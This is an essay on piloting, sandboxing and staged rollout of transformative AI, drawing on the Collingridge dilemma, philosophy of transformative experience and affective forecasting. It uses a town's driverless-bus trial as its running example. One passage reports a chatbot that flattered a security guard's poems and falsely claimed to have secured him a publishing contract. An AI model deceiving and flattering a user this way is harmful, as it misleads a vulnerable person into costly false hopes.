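# Trying transformative AI before adopting it for good: pilots, sandboxes, staged release and their limits

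## What a trial before commitment is meant to achieve

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and daily life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the research institute LawAI, Winter and Bullock (2026) see a real possibility that it will arrive within ten years. They are also deeply uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks will follow, and how a society could best capture the benefits while limiting the risks. Because of that uncertainty, some developers, regulators and scholars propose introducing the technology in steps, so that people can find out how they like the results before deciding whether to make the change permanent.

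Drug companies run clinical trials, and governments try out a new benefit in a few districts before extending it to the whole country. A transformed economy is harder to try out than a drug or a benefit, partly because the people who try it may change along with it. The question is whether a trial can give people an informed preference about such a world, meaning what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, including what living in it is like.

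### The terms, applied to a bus service

A trial is any limited exposure to a change that people arrange to inform a later decision on whether to commit to it. For example, a town council that is considering replacing its bus drivers with software holds a trial if it runs driverless buses for six months and then votes on whether to keep them. The same six months would be a launch if the council had already signed for a permanent fleet, even if it reviewed the results.

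A pilot is a trial that covers only some of the people, places or organisations that full adoption would reach, such as driverless buses on two of a town's twenty routes. In practice, people use the word more loosely. In *Trying It Out*, a review for the British Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve it for rigorous early evaluations of a policy that ministers could still change. His panel had found that officials called some policies pilots when nobody intended to change them, and called some real tests "pathfinders" or "trailblazers". One minister reported having had a list of such labels to choose from.

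In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Here the transport regulator might let one company run driverless buses for a year while officials inspect the logs. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, provides for a controlled framework in which firms develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authority and "where appropriate in real-world conditions". The public may not be involved, because the testing can take place before the product reaches the market, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* explains. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists lower legal uncertainty and more venture investment as the benefits of sandboxes in finance. These benefits are real, but a council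 would learn little from them about what its passengers think.

Staged deployment means releasing a technology to successively larger groups, or in successively stronger versions, with a chance to stop between stages. The council might begin with slow buses, daylight hours and an attendant on board, then remove the attendant, then add the night routes. A staged deployment usually continues unless somebody halts it, whereas a pilot usually ends by default.

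A reversible rollout is adoption designed so that people can undo it without unacceptable expense or harm. It can be large and sudden. The council could switch all twenty routes in one weekend, provided it kept the old buses in working order and paid the drivers a retainer. Bergen (2015), in *Reversible experiments*, sets two requirements for a reversible technology. People must be able to stop its further development and use, and to undo its undesirable consequences. If the drivers have already lost their homes, switching off the new buses meets only the first requirement.

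### Finding faults, adapting institutions, learning what people want

People run trials for several reasons and tend to talk as if one trial could serve them all. When OpenAI argued for gradual release in 2023, it cited, within a few sentences, learning from real use, giving institutions time to adapt, and letting people work out "what they want while the stakes are relatively low". Government pilots also mix purposes. *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), from the Policy Innovation Research Unit, records a seminar at which the researcher Stefanie Ettelt described English health pilots that officials had meant as experiments, early implementation, demonstrations for others to copy and practice in running the policy. This mixture made it hard for evaluators to produce findings that policymakers could use.

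Finding faults in a product is the easiest of these aims to achieve. Engineers want to know whether the bus brakes for shadows, and everyone agrees that it should not. Jowell describes a case of this kind, in which the British government wanted to know whether house sales would go more smoothly if sellers assembled the searches, title documents and a condition report before putting a home on the market. A pilot in Bristol, covering 159 privately owned homes and 30 new plots, produced evidence that they would and exposed problems with the condition report that officials could then correct.

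A trial can also give institutions time to adapt. Insurers have to decide who pays when a driverless bus hits a cyclist, and the police have to decide whom to stop. *Society as a laboratory to experiment with new technologies* treats this mutual adjustment of technology and society as a separate challenge from predicting benefits and hazards. Jowell's review describes an example, in which courts in Glasgow and Fife tried sentencing drug users to supervised treatment. The sentence looked promising enough for a national rollout, but some areas lacked suitable treatment facilities, and the greatest difficulty was getting the different agencies to work together.

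One aim of a trial is to find out what people want, and a trial can fail at this while achieving the other two. The buses might run safely, with the insurance settled, and residents might still discover that they dislike boarding an empty vehicle at midnight, or that they value the late service so much that they no longer mind the empty vehicle. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, uses the term "moral learning" for something close to this, finding out how values play out in practice and how the balance between them might shift once a technology arrives. Official practice has paid less attention to moral learning. Jowell distinguishes impact pilots, which test what a policy does, from process pilots, which test how best to deliver it. Either kind could end without anyone asking whether the people who had lived with the policy wanted it to stay.

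The aims can also conflict, because a long, smooth period of adjustment helps institutions but weakens the option of refusing the technology. Each time an institution adapts to driverless buses, by rewriting its insurance terms or closing its driving school, it makes going back harder.

### Irreversibility as a matter of cost

Few changes are impossible to undo. Ten years after the last driver left, the council could still recruit and train new ones, buy buses with steering wheels and find a site to replace the depot that is now a block of flats, but it would cost a great deal. David Collingridge, who worked at Aston University's Technology Policy Unit and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and cheaply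 (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). He called the expense of putting a mistaken decision right its "control cost" (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

A change is irreversible to the extent that going back is expensive, slow or incomplete. Burying high-level nuclear waste is very hard to undo, and Bergen concludes that nobody can call it reversible. The bus service is fairly easy to undo at first but becomes harder to undo as people come to rely on it. Reversibility also differs from person to person. A passenger who regrets the change may lose a little convenience while a driver loses a trade, so even if the council finds it acceptable to reverse the rollout, some of the people in it may already be unable to go back.

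### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's best-known argument gives a reason to run a trial before commitment. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they do know, change has become expensive and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on the first half of the problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but nobody could anticipate the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today those effects are easy to see, but cities, jobs and supply chains depend on the car.

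Collingridge called this kind of dependence entrenchment. Other technologies develop around the first, so changing it requires changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, adds a political mechanism, in which groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Genus and Stirling describe a third mechanism, which Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the ample supply, and demand grows as a result. Similarly, a council that sells its depot because it expects driverless buses to stay makes them more likely to stay.

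Collingridge thought there was a way out of the dilemma, but not through better forecasting. In his view, people decide about new technologies under ignorance, meaning they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. They should therefore favour decisions that are easy to correct, with small units, short lead times, low fixed costs and several alternatives kept available. (Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known its option value.) *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests two other approaches, regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence and early prediction of the futures a technology might bring. The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, builds on Collingridge's approach. He proposes introducing a technology gradually, openly treating this as an experiment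 on society, and using what is learned to improve the technology. According to *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, this is a genuine experiment only if somebody monitors the effects closely and it can in principle be stopped.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have budgeted for measuring it. A developer cannot put every resource into detecting errors, so someone has to judge which errors are likely and how bad they would be. That takes some of the foresight Collingridge had given up on. Croy nevertheless concludes that prediction is possible by degrees, and that developers who know little should make sure some of the alternatives they pursue are correctable. Trials raise the same problem because their designers must guess in advance what to look for, and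 a council that counts only collisions may miss other effects.

The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies have limited many technological dangers. Scientists already understand the physical routes by which a new factory's pollutants travel, and airlines and nuclear plants build precaution into their equipment and routines. The record is worse when a technology's effects depend on how people respond to it, or when the technology is loosely defined. The article names artificial intelligence among the loosely defined technologies, and AI's effects on work and daily life also depend on how people respond. More recently, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after the systems were in wide use.

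Collingridge wrote about harmful consequences. Trying to learn what people want raises a further problem, because entrenchment changes both the technology and the people judging it. People who grew up with cars know far more about living with them than anyone did in 1908, but growing up with cars has also shaped them.

### Six conditions

A trial is an attempt to learn some of what people would otherwise learn only after committing, while it is still easy to act on. It can justify a commitment only if six conditions hold.

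1. Knowledge: people can learn from the trial what the changed world would be like for them. A few months of riding a novelty may tell them very little about a life in which hardly anyone drives for a living.
2. Authority of the later preference: the preference they hold afterwards deserves to count. Residents might approve of the buses at the end only because they have grown used to them, or because the operator has spent six months winning them over.
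3. Scale: the change at small scale resembles the change at full scale. Two driverless routes leave drivers' wages where they were, whereas driverless buses in every town would not.
4. Time: the effects appear while the trial lasts. If the buses slowly empty the high street, or fill it, a six-month trial will be over before anyone can tell.
5. A way back: people can undo the trial at acceptable cost. By the day of the vote the drivers may have taken other jobs and the old buses may have gone for scrap.
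6. A real decision: someone entitled to decide does so before the commitment is made. The council may have signed the contract already, in which case the trial is what Jowell calls redundant, or the operator may have made the choice in the council's place.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Making a trial bigger and longer can teach more, but it also makes the trial harder to undo. If the council ran all twenty routes without drivers for fifteen years, it would learn a great deal about driverless buses, but it would have few drivers left to call back if it wanted to reverse the change. For some technologies, there may be no amount of exposure that is both large enough to learn from and small enough to reverse.

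The list overlaps with van de Poel's sixteen conditions for when it is acceptable to experiment on people, which he derives from the ethics of medical research. They include being able to stop the experiment, scaling it up deliberately, avoiding lock-in, getting approval from a democratically legitimate body, and ensuring that any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. The conditions offer less guidance on whether the result is a good reason to commit. The approval he requires covers the experiment, not the permanent change that might follow, and none of the conditions addresses whether a preference formed during the experiment should carry weight.

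## Whether anyone can know in advance what a changed life would be worth

A trial is useful only if people can learn from it what the changed world would be like for them. Philosophers disagree about how well anyone can learn what even one unfamiliar life would be like. Most of their examples concern one person considering whether to have a child, change career or convert to a religion. A society deciding whether to reorganise its economy faces the same difficulty many times over.

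### Mill's judges and the fully informed self

John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who had tried both, whom he called competent judges. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) states the idea behind this test. If a person is fully acquainted with two things and, moral considerations aside, prefers one for its own sake, then that one does more for her well-being, whatever else is true of the two. A pilot is meant to produce such judges. After a six-month bus pilot, passengers who have used both kinds of bus can compare them, which nobody could do before.

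A family of theories grew out of this test, which base a person's good on her desires but correct for her mistakes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds them up in stages. On the simplest version, something is good for me if I want it, but this fails because I may want a drug whose long-term effects I know nothing about. The next version counts only what I would want if I had the relevant information. But I might misunderstand the information, and even a perfect grasp of the plots of two films would not tell me which to see, because I also need to know how each would affect me. The final version therefore counts only what I would want if I knew about every life open to me, could understand what I knew, had experienced those lives and reasoned well about means and ends. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) is one influential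 account of this kind.

What a person's fully informed self wants may be a poor guide to what is good for her as she is. Someone who has learned advanced mathematics will want hard theorems to prove, but an uneducated labourer would get nothing from them. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that compares these theories with a proposal for machine ethics, gives the example of a person who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. In 1986 Peter Railton dealt with such cases by turning the informed self into an adviser. On his account, my good is what I would want my actual self to want if I were "fully and vividly informed" about my situation and made no errors of reasoning.

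David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should bother to correct them. People replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, a new battery would improve nothing. Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate understanding of the option she is considering. A careful ice cream taster rinses her mouth between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time and varies the order, so that things like the after-effects of toothpaste don't distort her judgment. These precautions don't presuppose a correct answer about which flavour she ought to like. A trial can have the same modest justification. Trying driverless buses is worthwhile if it leads residents to want or reject the actual service rather than the advertised one, even if it doesn't uncover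 a preference they had all along.

### Lives that no single judge can compare

Railton's adviser has to know every life open to a person well enough to rank it against the others. In the mid-1990s two philosophers argued that nobody could do this, even in principle. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, and Connie Rosati attacked it six months later in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Their arguments differ in detail but share a core:

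1. On a full-information account, what is good for a person depends on how she would rank the lives open to her if she fully knew each of them.
2. Some lives she can know only by living them, because part of what there is to know is how events feel to someone who lives that way.
3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.
4. To rank such lives she would therefore have to occupy several conflicting points of view at once.
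5. Nobody can do that, because taking up one point of view excludes taking up another that conflicts with it.
6. So there is no standpoint from which she could rank all the lives, and the account cannot say what is good for her.

Shemmer thinks this objection succeeds against the theory as its defenders usually state it. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains the claim about bias by contrasting a choice of life with a choice between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone choosing between a life spent attending closely to other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a particular kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable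 that she had no character of her own to base a preference on.

Mill noticed part of this problem in *Utilitarianism*, where he wrote that most people easily lose the capacity for nobler feelings if their occupation and company give them no chance to exercise it. The people he considers competent to judge between two ways of life must have kept the capacity to appreciate both, and few people would if the two were very different.

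One way to defend the theory is to have the adviser live the lives in turn. Her memory of each life is removed when it ends, so that it doesn't affect how she experiences the next. After the last one, she gets all her memories back and ranks the lives. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Sobel presents this as the most plausible way for anyone to gain the experience the theory demands, but rejects it, mainly because suddenly remembering a life is very unlike living it. A woman who remembers forty years each as a nun, a gambler and a soldier no longer sees prayer as the nun did, so she may be a bad judge of the nun's life. Sobel also suspects that the process would drive her insane. A defender could stipulate an adviser who stays sane, but an adviser that robust might be too unlike the original person to set a standard for her.

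The worry about insanity depends on how much a human mind can take, and a defender can always imagine a sturdier mind. The worry about memory is harder to answer, and it applies to ordinary trials. People who finish a pilot judge it after returning to their usual lives. A woman who spends a year without a job and then returns to work is comparing a remembered year with a present one, and she does so with the concerns of someone who has a job. Asking her during the year reverses the problem, since she is then remembering her working life. Real participants also lack the adviser's amnesia, so the order in which they try things affects how they judge them.

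Sobel also objects that the adviser's outlook would change over time, so a person would have many advisers, one for each moment, and they might disagree. His other objection is that an adviser who had known perfection might decide that her ordinary counterpart was better off dead, much as people might judge life after a severe brain injury by what they had lost.

The essay adapts Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, which replaces the single judge with many simulated versions of a person. These versions have developed along different paths, and they vote and bargain over their disagreements. None of them has to forget anything, but each has lived only some of the lives and may misjudge the rest. Although that could make the parliament unusable as a definition of what is good for someone, the essay argues that it may be tolerable in a method for finding out roughly what is good for her.

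The people running a trial do not need to rank every possible life. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments count only against theories that require a person to know all there is to know about her options. Rosati might accept a theory that required only all that a person is capable of knowing. Norlin also doubts she has shown that the ideal adviser is impossible rather than very hard to imagine. There is still a serious difficulty with comparing ways of life that suit different kinds of people. A resident can try a driverless bus without becoming someone else, but it is less clear that she can do the same with a life in which nobody needs her to work.

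### New knowledge and changed values

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) moved the problem from an imaginary adviser to an ordinary person making a decision. Paul argues that an experience can transform someone by teaching them something they could not have learned without it, or by changing what they care about. She is mainly interested in experiences that do both, such as becoming a parent, but an experience can do one without the other.

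Many people love durian and many others hate it. If you have never eaten it, you can read about its smell and chemistry and still not know how it would taste to you. You can find out by eating a mouthful, which will leave you otherwise much the same. In Paul's vampire case, a painless bite would turn you permanently into a vampire. Friends who have already changed say that they love it, but that no human could understand what it is like. You cannot know how a vampire's life feels, or what you would care about once you were living it. You might well enjoy that life, but with a vampire's tastes rather than the ones you have now.

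People's values can also change when they already know what the new experience will be like. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who is choosing between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the work would then suit her. Shemmer gives a starker case, in which the fully informed version of a man has converted to a religion, though the facts permit the conversion without requiring it. The unconverted man could learn everything the convert knows and still reasonably decline to convert.

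People can gain missing knowledge from a trial, but they can't learn from it which values to judge by. If Aneri spends six months with the police before deciding, she will learn more about the work, but she may also pick up some of a police officer's values. Her approval at the end would come partly from what she had learned and partly from how her values had changed, and she would have trouble telling how much came from each.

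Paul's argument about knowledge starts from the standard theory of rational choice. On that theory, a person lists the possible outcomes of each action, judges how probable each one is, and decides how much she values it (its utility). She multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Paul argues that how much she values some outcomes depends on what it is like to live through them. If she cannot know what parenthood is like, she cannot know its utility, so she cannot complete the calculation and reason her way to a choice.

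Pettigrew points out that this argument challenges how a person reasons but leaves open whether a best choice exists. Someone who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would have taken one may still be doing what is best by her own standards. A couple might likewise make the choice that suits them without being able to say why. That would not help a government much, because it has to give reasons for what it does.

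The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several critics who deny that people are ever completely ignorant of what a life-changing experience will be like. Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence about parenthood. Sharadin adds that many childless people, including philosophy graduate students, already know about being short of money and sleep. Arpaly blames the ignorance on poor imagination. For example, most people have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, although they could have worked it out.

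Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have gone through the transformation. This makes her claim hard to refute, since any successful prediction shows only that the experience was not new to the person who made it. It also narrows the claim, because whether someone can know what a change would be like then depends on what they have already lived through. A retired bus driver and a twenty-year-old trainee may differ in how well they can picture a world with little paid work.

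### Choosing when the value is unknown

A person who does not know how much she would value an outcome can also treat this as one more uncertainty. Pettigrew defends this reply with a simplified example. Suppose that 30 per cent of parents would rather not have had the experience and score it at −12, 60 per cent find it good but no better than other good things in life and score it at 3, and 10 per cent value it above everything else and score it at 10. Someone who has no reason to think herself unusual can use these shares as her probabilities. The expected value of becoming a parent is then 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If she scores a childless life at 0, she should narrowly decide against having a child, even though seven parents in ten are glad they had one.

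Paul objects that anyone who decides by consulting other people's reactions is alienated from her own decision, because their reactions have taken the place of hers. Pettigrew replies that she consults them only as evidence of how she would react. Sarah Moss doubts that the evidence is good enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know that her chance is one in two, because she cannot rule out that she will decline it, which would put her in the group with the much lower rate. Moss holds that a probability cannot be a reason to act unless the person knows it.

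Pettigrew's method cannot yet be applied to a transformed economy, because nobody has lived in one and could be surveyed about it. Participants in a trial could supply the percentages the method needs, and people who had not taken part could then use them. Moss's doubt would apply each time they did so, because people who volunteer for a year without work may differ in the ways that matter from people who would lose their jobs against their will.

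Pettigrew's sum also assumes that a person can list the possibilities. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson see transformative choices as ones in which she expects to become aware of possibilities she cannot yet describe. They think she can still plan rationally. She might, for instance, set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of" and ask whether such surprises are more likely to be good or bad. A city official in 1908 could not have listed leaded petrol among the car's effects, but could have expected that some large effect was missing from the list. That expectation gives the official a reason to keep the decision reversible, but is much less help in deciding how much to give up to do so.

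### Weighing present values against later ones

Suppose Aneri somehow knew exactly what police work would be like. She would still have to decide whether to judge it by the values she has today or by those she would acquire. Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation whose members are her selves at different times. The present self is its chief executive and decides on behalf of them all. She relies on her own current beliefs about what will happen, but for values she takes a weighted average across her past, present and future selves. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an action *a* is

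$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_i \, U_i(a, s)$$

Here *s* is a possible outcome, and *P* is the probability her present self gives it if she does *a*. *U*ᵢ is how much her self at time *i* values that outcome, and αᵢ is the weight her present self gives to that self.

A lot depends on how Aneri weights her present and future selves. Suppose she now scores conservation at 6 and police work at 3. Suppose also that conservation work would not change her values, but a few years in the police would bring her to score police work at 7. If she weights both selves equally, conservation scores 6 and police work scores 5. If she gives her future self four-fifths of the weight, police work scores 6.2 and conservation still scores 6.

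Pettigrew suggests setting the weights by how closely the selves are connected, which depends on whether one has benefited from the other's sacrifices and on how far they share memories, beliefs and values. This tends to count against deep changes, because the more an experience would alter a person, the less she shares with her later self and the less that self's approval counts. Derek Parfit described an extreme case, a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune. He tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he ever loses his ideals. Under Pettigrew's proposal, he could give almost no weight to the views of the contented landowner he might become.

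Paul objects that this treats my future self as a third party whose interests I balance against my own, when the difficulty is that she will be me. The method also requires comparing selves who value different things on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult.

Even so, Pettigrew's framework shows why it is a mistake, though a tempting one, to choose something because you will be glad afterwards that you did. He describes Deborah, who has a virus that will be gone in three months and can conceive a child now or wait until then. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Yet if she went ahead, she would probably love that child and prefer having it to having had any other. She would then be comparing the life she chose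 with the life she passed up, using values she acquired by choosing. Pettigrew argues that she should instead work out how much she would value her life after each choice, using the values she would hold after that choice, and compare the two.

Regret can mislead in the same way. If Cheragh, another of his characters, wrote a novel, her literary standards would rise and she would wish she had not written it. If she never wrote it, she would wish she had. So when passengers vote at the end of a pilot to keep the driverless buses, the vote alone does not show that they are better off. Without the pilot, they might have been just as content by the values they would have had.

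### Choosing for the sake of finding out

Paul proposes that a person who cannot know what an experience would be worth to her decide by asking how much she values discovering what it is like, whether it turns out to be pleasant or unpleasant. Someone who has never tasted durian cannot know whether she would enjoy it, but she can know whether she wants to find out what it tastes like. A prospective parent would similarly ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become.

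Pettigrew objects that the new question has the same outcomes as the old one, including the risk that the durian tastes revolting, because the only way to discover its taste is to eat it. He argues that Paul gets an answer only by ignoring everything except novelty, and that she could have got one just as easily by considering only beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that curiosity seems a poor reason for having a child, because it takes no account of the child. Curiosity also gives no guidance to someone choosing between two unfamiliar lives, since she would discover something either way.

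Agnes Callard's alternative is aspiration. Someone who hopes to become a wine connoisseur cannot yet taste what connoisseurs taste, but she has a vague idea that it is worth appreciating. She can act on that idea provisionally and improve it as she learns.

Both proposals make a better case for a trial than for a permanent commitment. Curiosity about the taste of durian is a good reason to try one, but a weak reason to commit to eating it for life. Curiosity can likewise justify a pilot that people join willingly and can leave, but by the time they have to decide about permanent adoption, they have already satisfied it and need another reason to continue. Callard's aspirant also needs to be able to stop, because she may find halfway along that what she dimly hoped for is not there.

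### What people can learn from a partial taste

Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has no desire for it because she has never tasted it. One bite would inform her very well, because the second bite will resemble the first, eating it will not make her a different person, and her enjoyment does not depend on having promised to eat pineapple for the rest of her life.

Krishnamurthy, one of Paul's critics, suggests that babysitting has enough in common with parenthood to tell a person something about it. A weekend looking after a friend's baby does teach the babysitter what interrupted sleep is like, but she experiences it as someone who would rather be out with her friends. In his preface, Pettigrew describes colleagues who became parents and came to value time with their child more than time with friends, although they liked their friends no less. The babysitter bears some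 of the burdens of parenthood without the attachment that changes how parents weigh them, and her responsibility ends on Sunday evening. She could easily conclude that parenthood would be worse for her than it actually would be. If the baby is placid, she might make the opposite mistake. Babysitting for longer would not help much, because that attachment and lasting responsibility come only with a child of her own.

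A month's holiday is a similarly poor guide to a life without paid work. Someone on holiday is still paid and has a job to go back to, and she enjoys the rest partly because she works before and after it. She learns what free time is like, but very little about how she would fill her days or what she would think of herself after ten years without a job.

A trial is more informative when it includes most of what the real thing involves. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about "big decisions" in 2006, thought that people could not make such decisions rationally in the economist's sense but could make them reasonably, by making the change less abrupt and leaving themselves a way out. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is a couple who live together before they marry. They share the rent and the housework and live with each other's moods, so they learn a good deal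 about being married while either of them can still leave.

A drawback of easing in is that people can be transformed through a series of small steps, none of which feels like a decision to become someone else. The same encyclopedia uses love as an example. Smiling at a new acquaintance does not transform anyone, and neither does having coffee or dinner together, but decades later the two people have changed in ways they could not have imagined at the start.

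### From persons to groups

For Ullmann-Margalit, a person "opts" when she makes a choice that will transform her and that she cannot take back, knowing that she is giving up another life. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies her distinction between opting, converting and drifting to groups as well as individuals. On Ji's reading, people drift when they move into a new life by small steps without noticing that they are committing themselves, and convert when outside pressure gives them new values in a way that overtakes their agency. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting or converting look like opting. A system ranks the paths, recommends one and attaches a probability of success. The person accepts the recommendation and seems to have chosen, but she has never had the chance to ask whether she wanted the goal.

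Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract for him with a 100,000-yuan advance. He prepared for a signing meeting that never took place. Eventually he took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou with more than five hundred printed pages of the conversation to ask for an explanation. A more ordinary example is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, even as AI automates the simpler programming tasks that junior staff used to do. Nobody has lied to her, but the career she chose may have changed by the time she graduates.

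The student's predicament adds to Paul's problem, because Paul's durian stays the same while people make up their minds about it. Ji supports the wider thesis with argument and examples, but does not measure how often people mistake drifting for choosing. The remedies are also general. Ji wants AI systems to flag when they are predicting a future whose worth people can judge only by living it, and to account for users who have little room for mistakes. Ji also wants institutions to keep alternatives visible before people commit, and to help them return to paths that bad guidance led them to abandon.

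Ji mostly treats persons and groups together, but their differences affect what a trial can achieve. A society, unlike Rosati's adviser, can hold two conflicting points of view at once. One town can adopt driverless buses while the next keeps its drivers, and the two can argue about it afterwards, like the members of Bostrom's parliament. But each town will still judge the other's life from the standpoint of its own, and most voters may not have lived with either arrangement for long.

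When a society adopts a transformative technology, it also changes who will later judge that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Morton's observation that students may arrive at elite universities with no wish to preserve the privileges of an elite, then graduate as members of one, with an interest in protecting it. These graduates have a disproportionate influence on the policies that determine which transforming experiences are open to everyone else. The first people to reorganise their lives around AI could end up with similar interests and influence.

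Groups can drift too, and gradual adoption makes this easier. A council might add night routes to its driverless service one year, withdraw the attendants the next and sell the depot the year after, each time for sensible reasons, without ever voting on whether to give up human drivers.

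## Previews without a trial: testimony, scenarios and simulations

Trials are slow and expensive, and a large one can be hard to stop. A council that wanted to know whether residents would like driverless buses could ask them to imagine the service, or ask people in a town that already has it. It could also build a mock-up, have officials role-play the next ten years, or use a computer model of each resident to predict their answers. All of these are cheaper than running the buses for six months, and they don't put drivers out of work.

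### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists use the term affective forecasting for predicting how something will make you feel. People are good at predicting whether the feeling will be pleasant. They know that a pay rise will please them and that being sacked will not. They are much worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, according to the research reviewed in the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022). Patients awaiting a kidney transplant, for example, expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher a year after the operation, on a scale of 0 to 100, but later reported a gain of 15. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) list similar overestimates of how people would feel after being assigned to a good or bad student dormitory, two months after a break-up, and five years after being refused academic tenure.

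One explanation is that people focus too much on what will change and forget what will stay the same. Californians and Midwesterners reported almost the same satisfaction with life, but both groups predicted that Californians would be happier, presumably because the question made them think of the weather. Another explanation is that people overlook how quickly they get used to things. Someone asked to picture a world without jobs is likely to make both mistakes, focusing on the missing job and imagining the first month without it rather than the fifth year.

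Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put a large class of these errors into one formula. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be how much a person values circumstances *c* when she is in state *s*, where the state covers anything that shapes her tastes, such as hunger, addiction or habit. If she is now in state *s*′, her prediction is

$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s')$$

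When α is 0 she predicts correctly, and when it is 1 she assumes that her tastes will never change. The evidence puts most people in between. In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry when it came, 78 per cent picked something unhealthy, compared with 26 per cent of those who were full and expected to be full. Among those who had just eaten but expected to be hungry, the figure was 56 per cent, so they allowed for only a little over half of the change. They had been hungry thousands of times before, whereas nobody has that much experience of living in an economy that doesn't need their work.

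Projection bias also affects when people commit. A person's enthusiasm for a car or a boat varies from day to day, and she tends to assume today's level will last. A buyer with only one chance is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But a buyer who can choose any day, and can't easily return what she buys, will tend to buy when she is unusually keen, so on average people buy too much. A council that can sign a contract for driverless buses at any meeting, but can't readily cancel it, is in much the same position.

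Forecasters can't correct for all this just by scaling their predictions down. They have to know how people adapt to the particular change, and for a new way of life that information is missing. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research in which healthy people estimated patients' quality of life more accurately after thinking about how patients adapt. Thinking about other parts of a patient's life made their estimates worse, although it should have helped if narrow attention was the problem. Noise seems to produce the opposite error, since people expect to get used to it but often find it more irritating over time.

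Adaptation may also depend on whether people think a change is permanent. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study of patients who had surgery to divert the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Those whose operation could later be reversed were less satisfied with life than those whose operation was permanent. The two groups may have differed in other ways. But if the reason is that people adapt better to what they can't change, participants in a trial could dislike an arrangement they would have come to accept had it been permanent.

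### Asking someone who has already done it

A person can ask somebody who has had an experience instead of trying to imagine it. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues compared the two methods in an experiment that Time described in *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). The 33 participants, all female students, went on five-minute speed dates. Before the date, some women got the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his height, hometown and favourite film. Others got only the score out of 100 that another woman had given her own date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date and afterwards recorded how much she had enjoyed it.

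The women who had seen only a stranger's score made errors 49 per cent smaller than those who had seen the profile. Yet 84 per cent of the women thought a profile would serve them better next time. In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel if a fellow student read a story they had written and assigned them an unflattering personality type. Some read descriptions of the types, and others learned only how one previous student had felt on being assigned the same type. The second group's errors were 63 per cent smaller.

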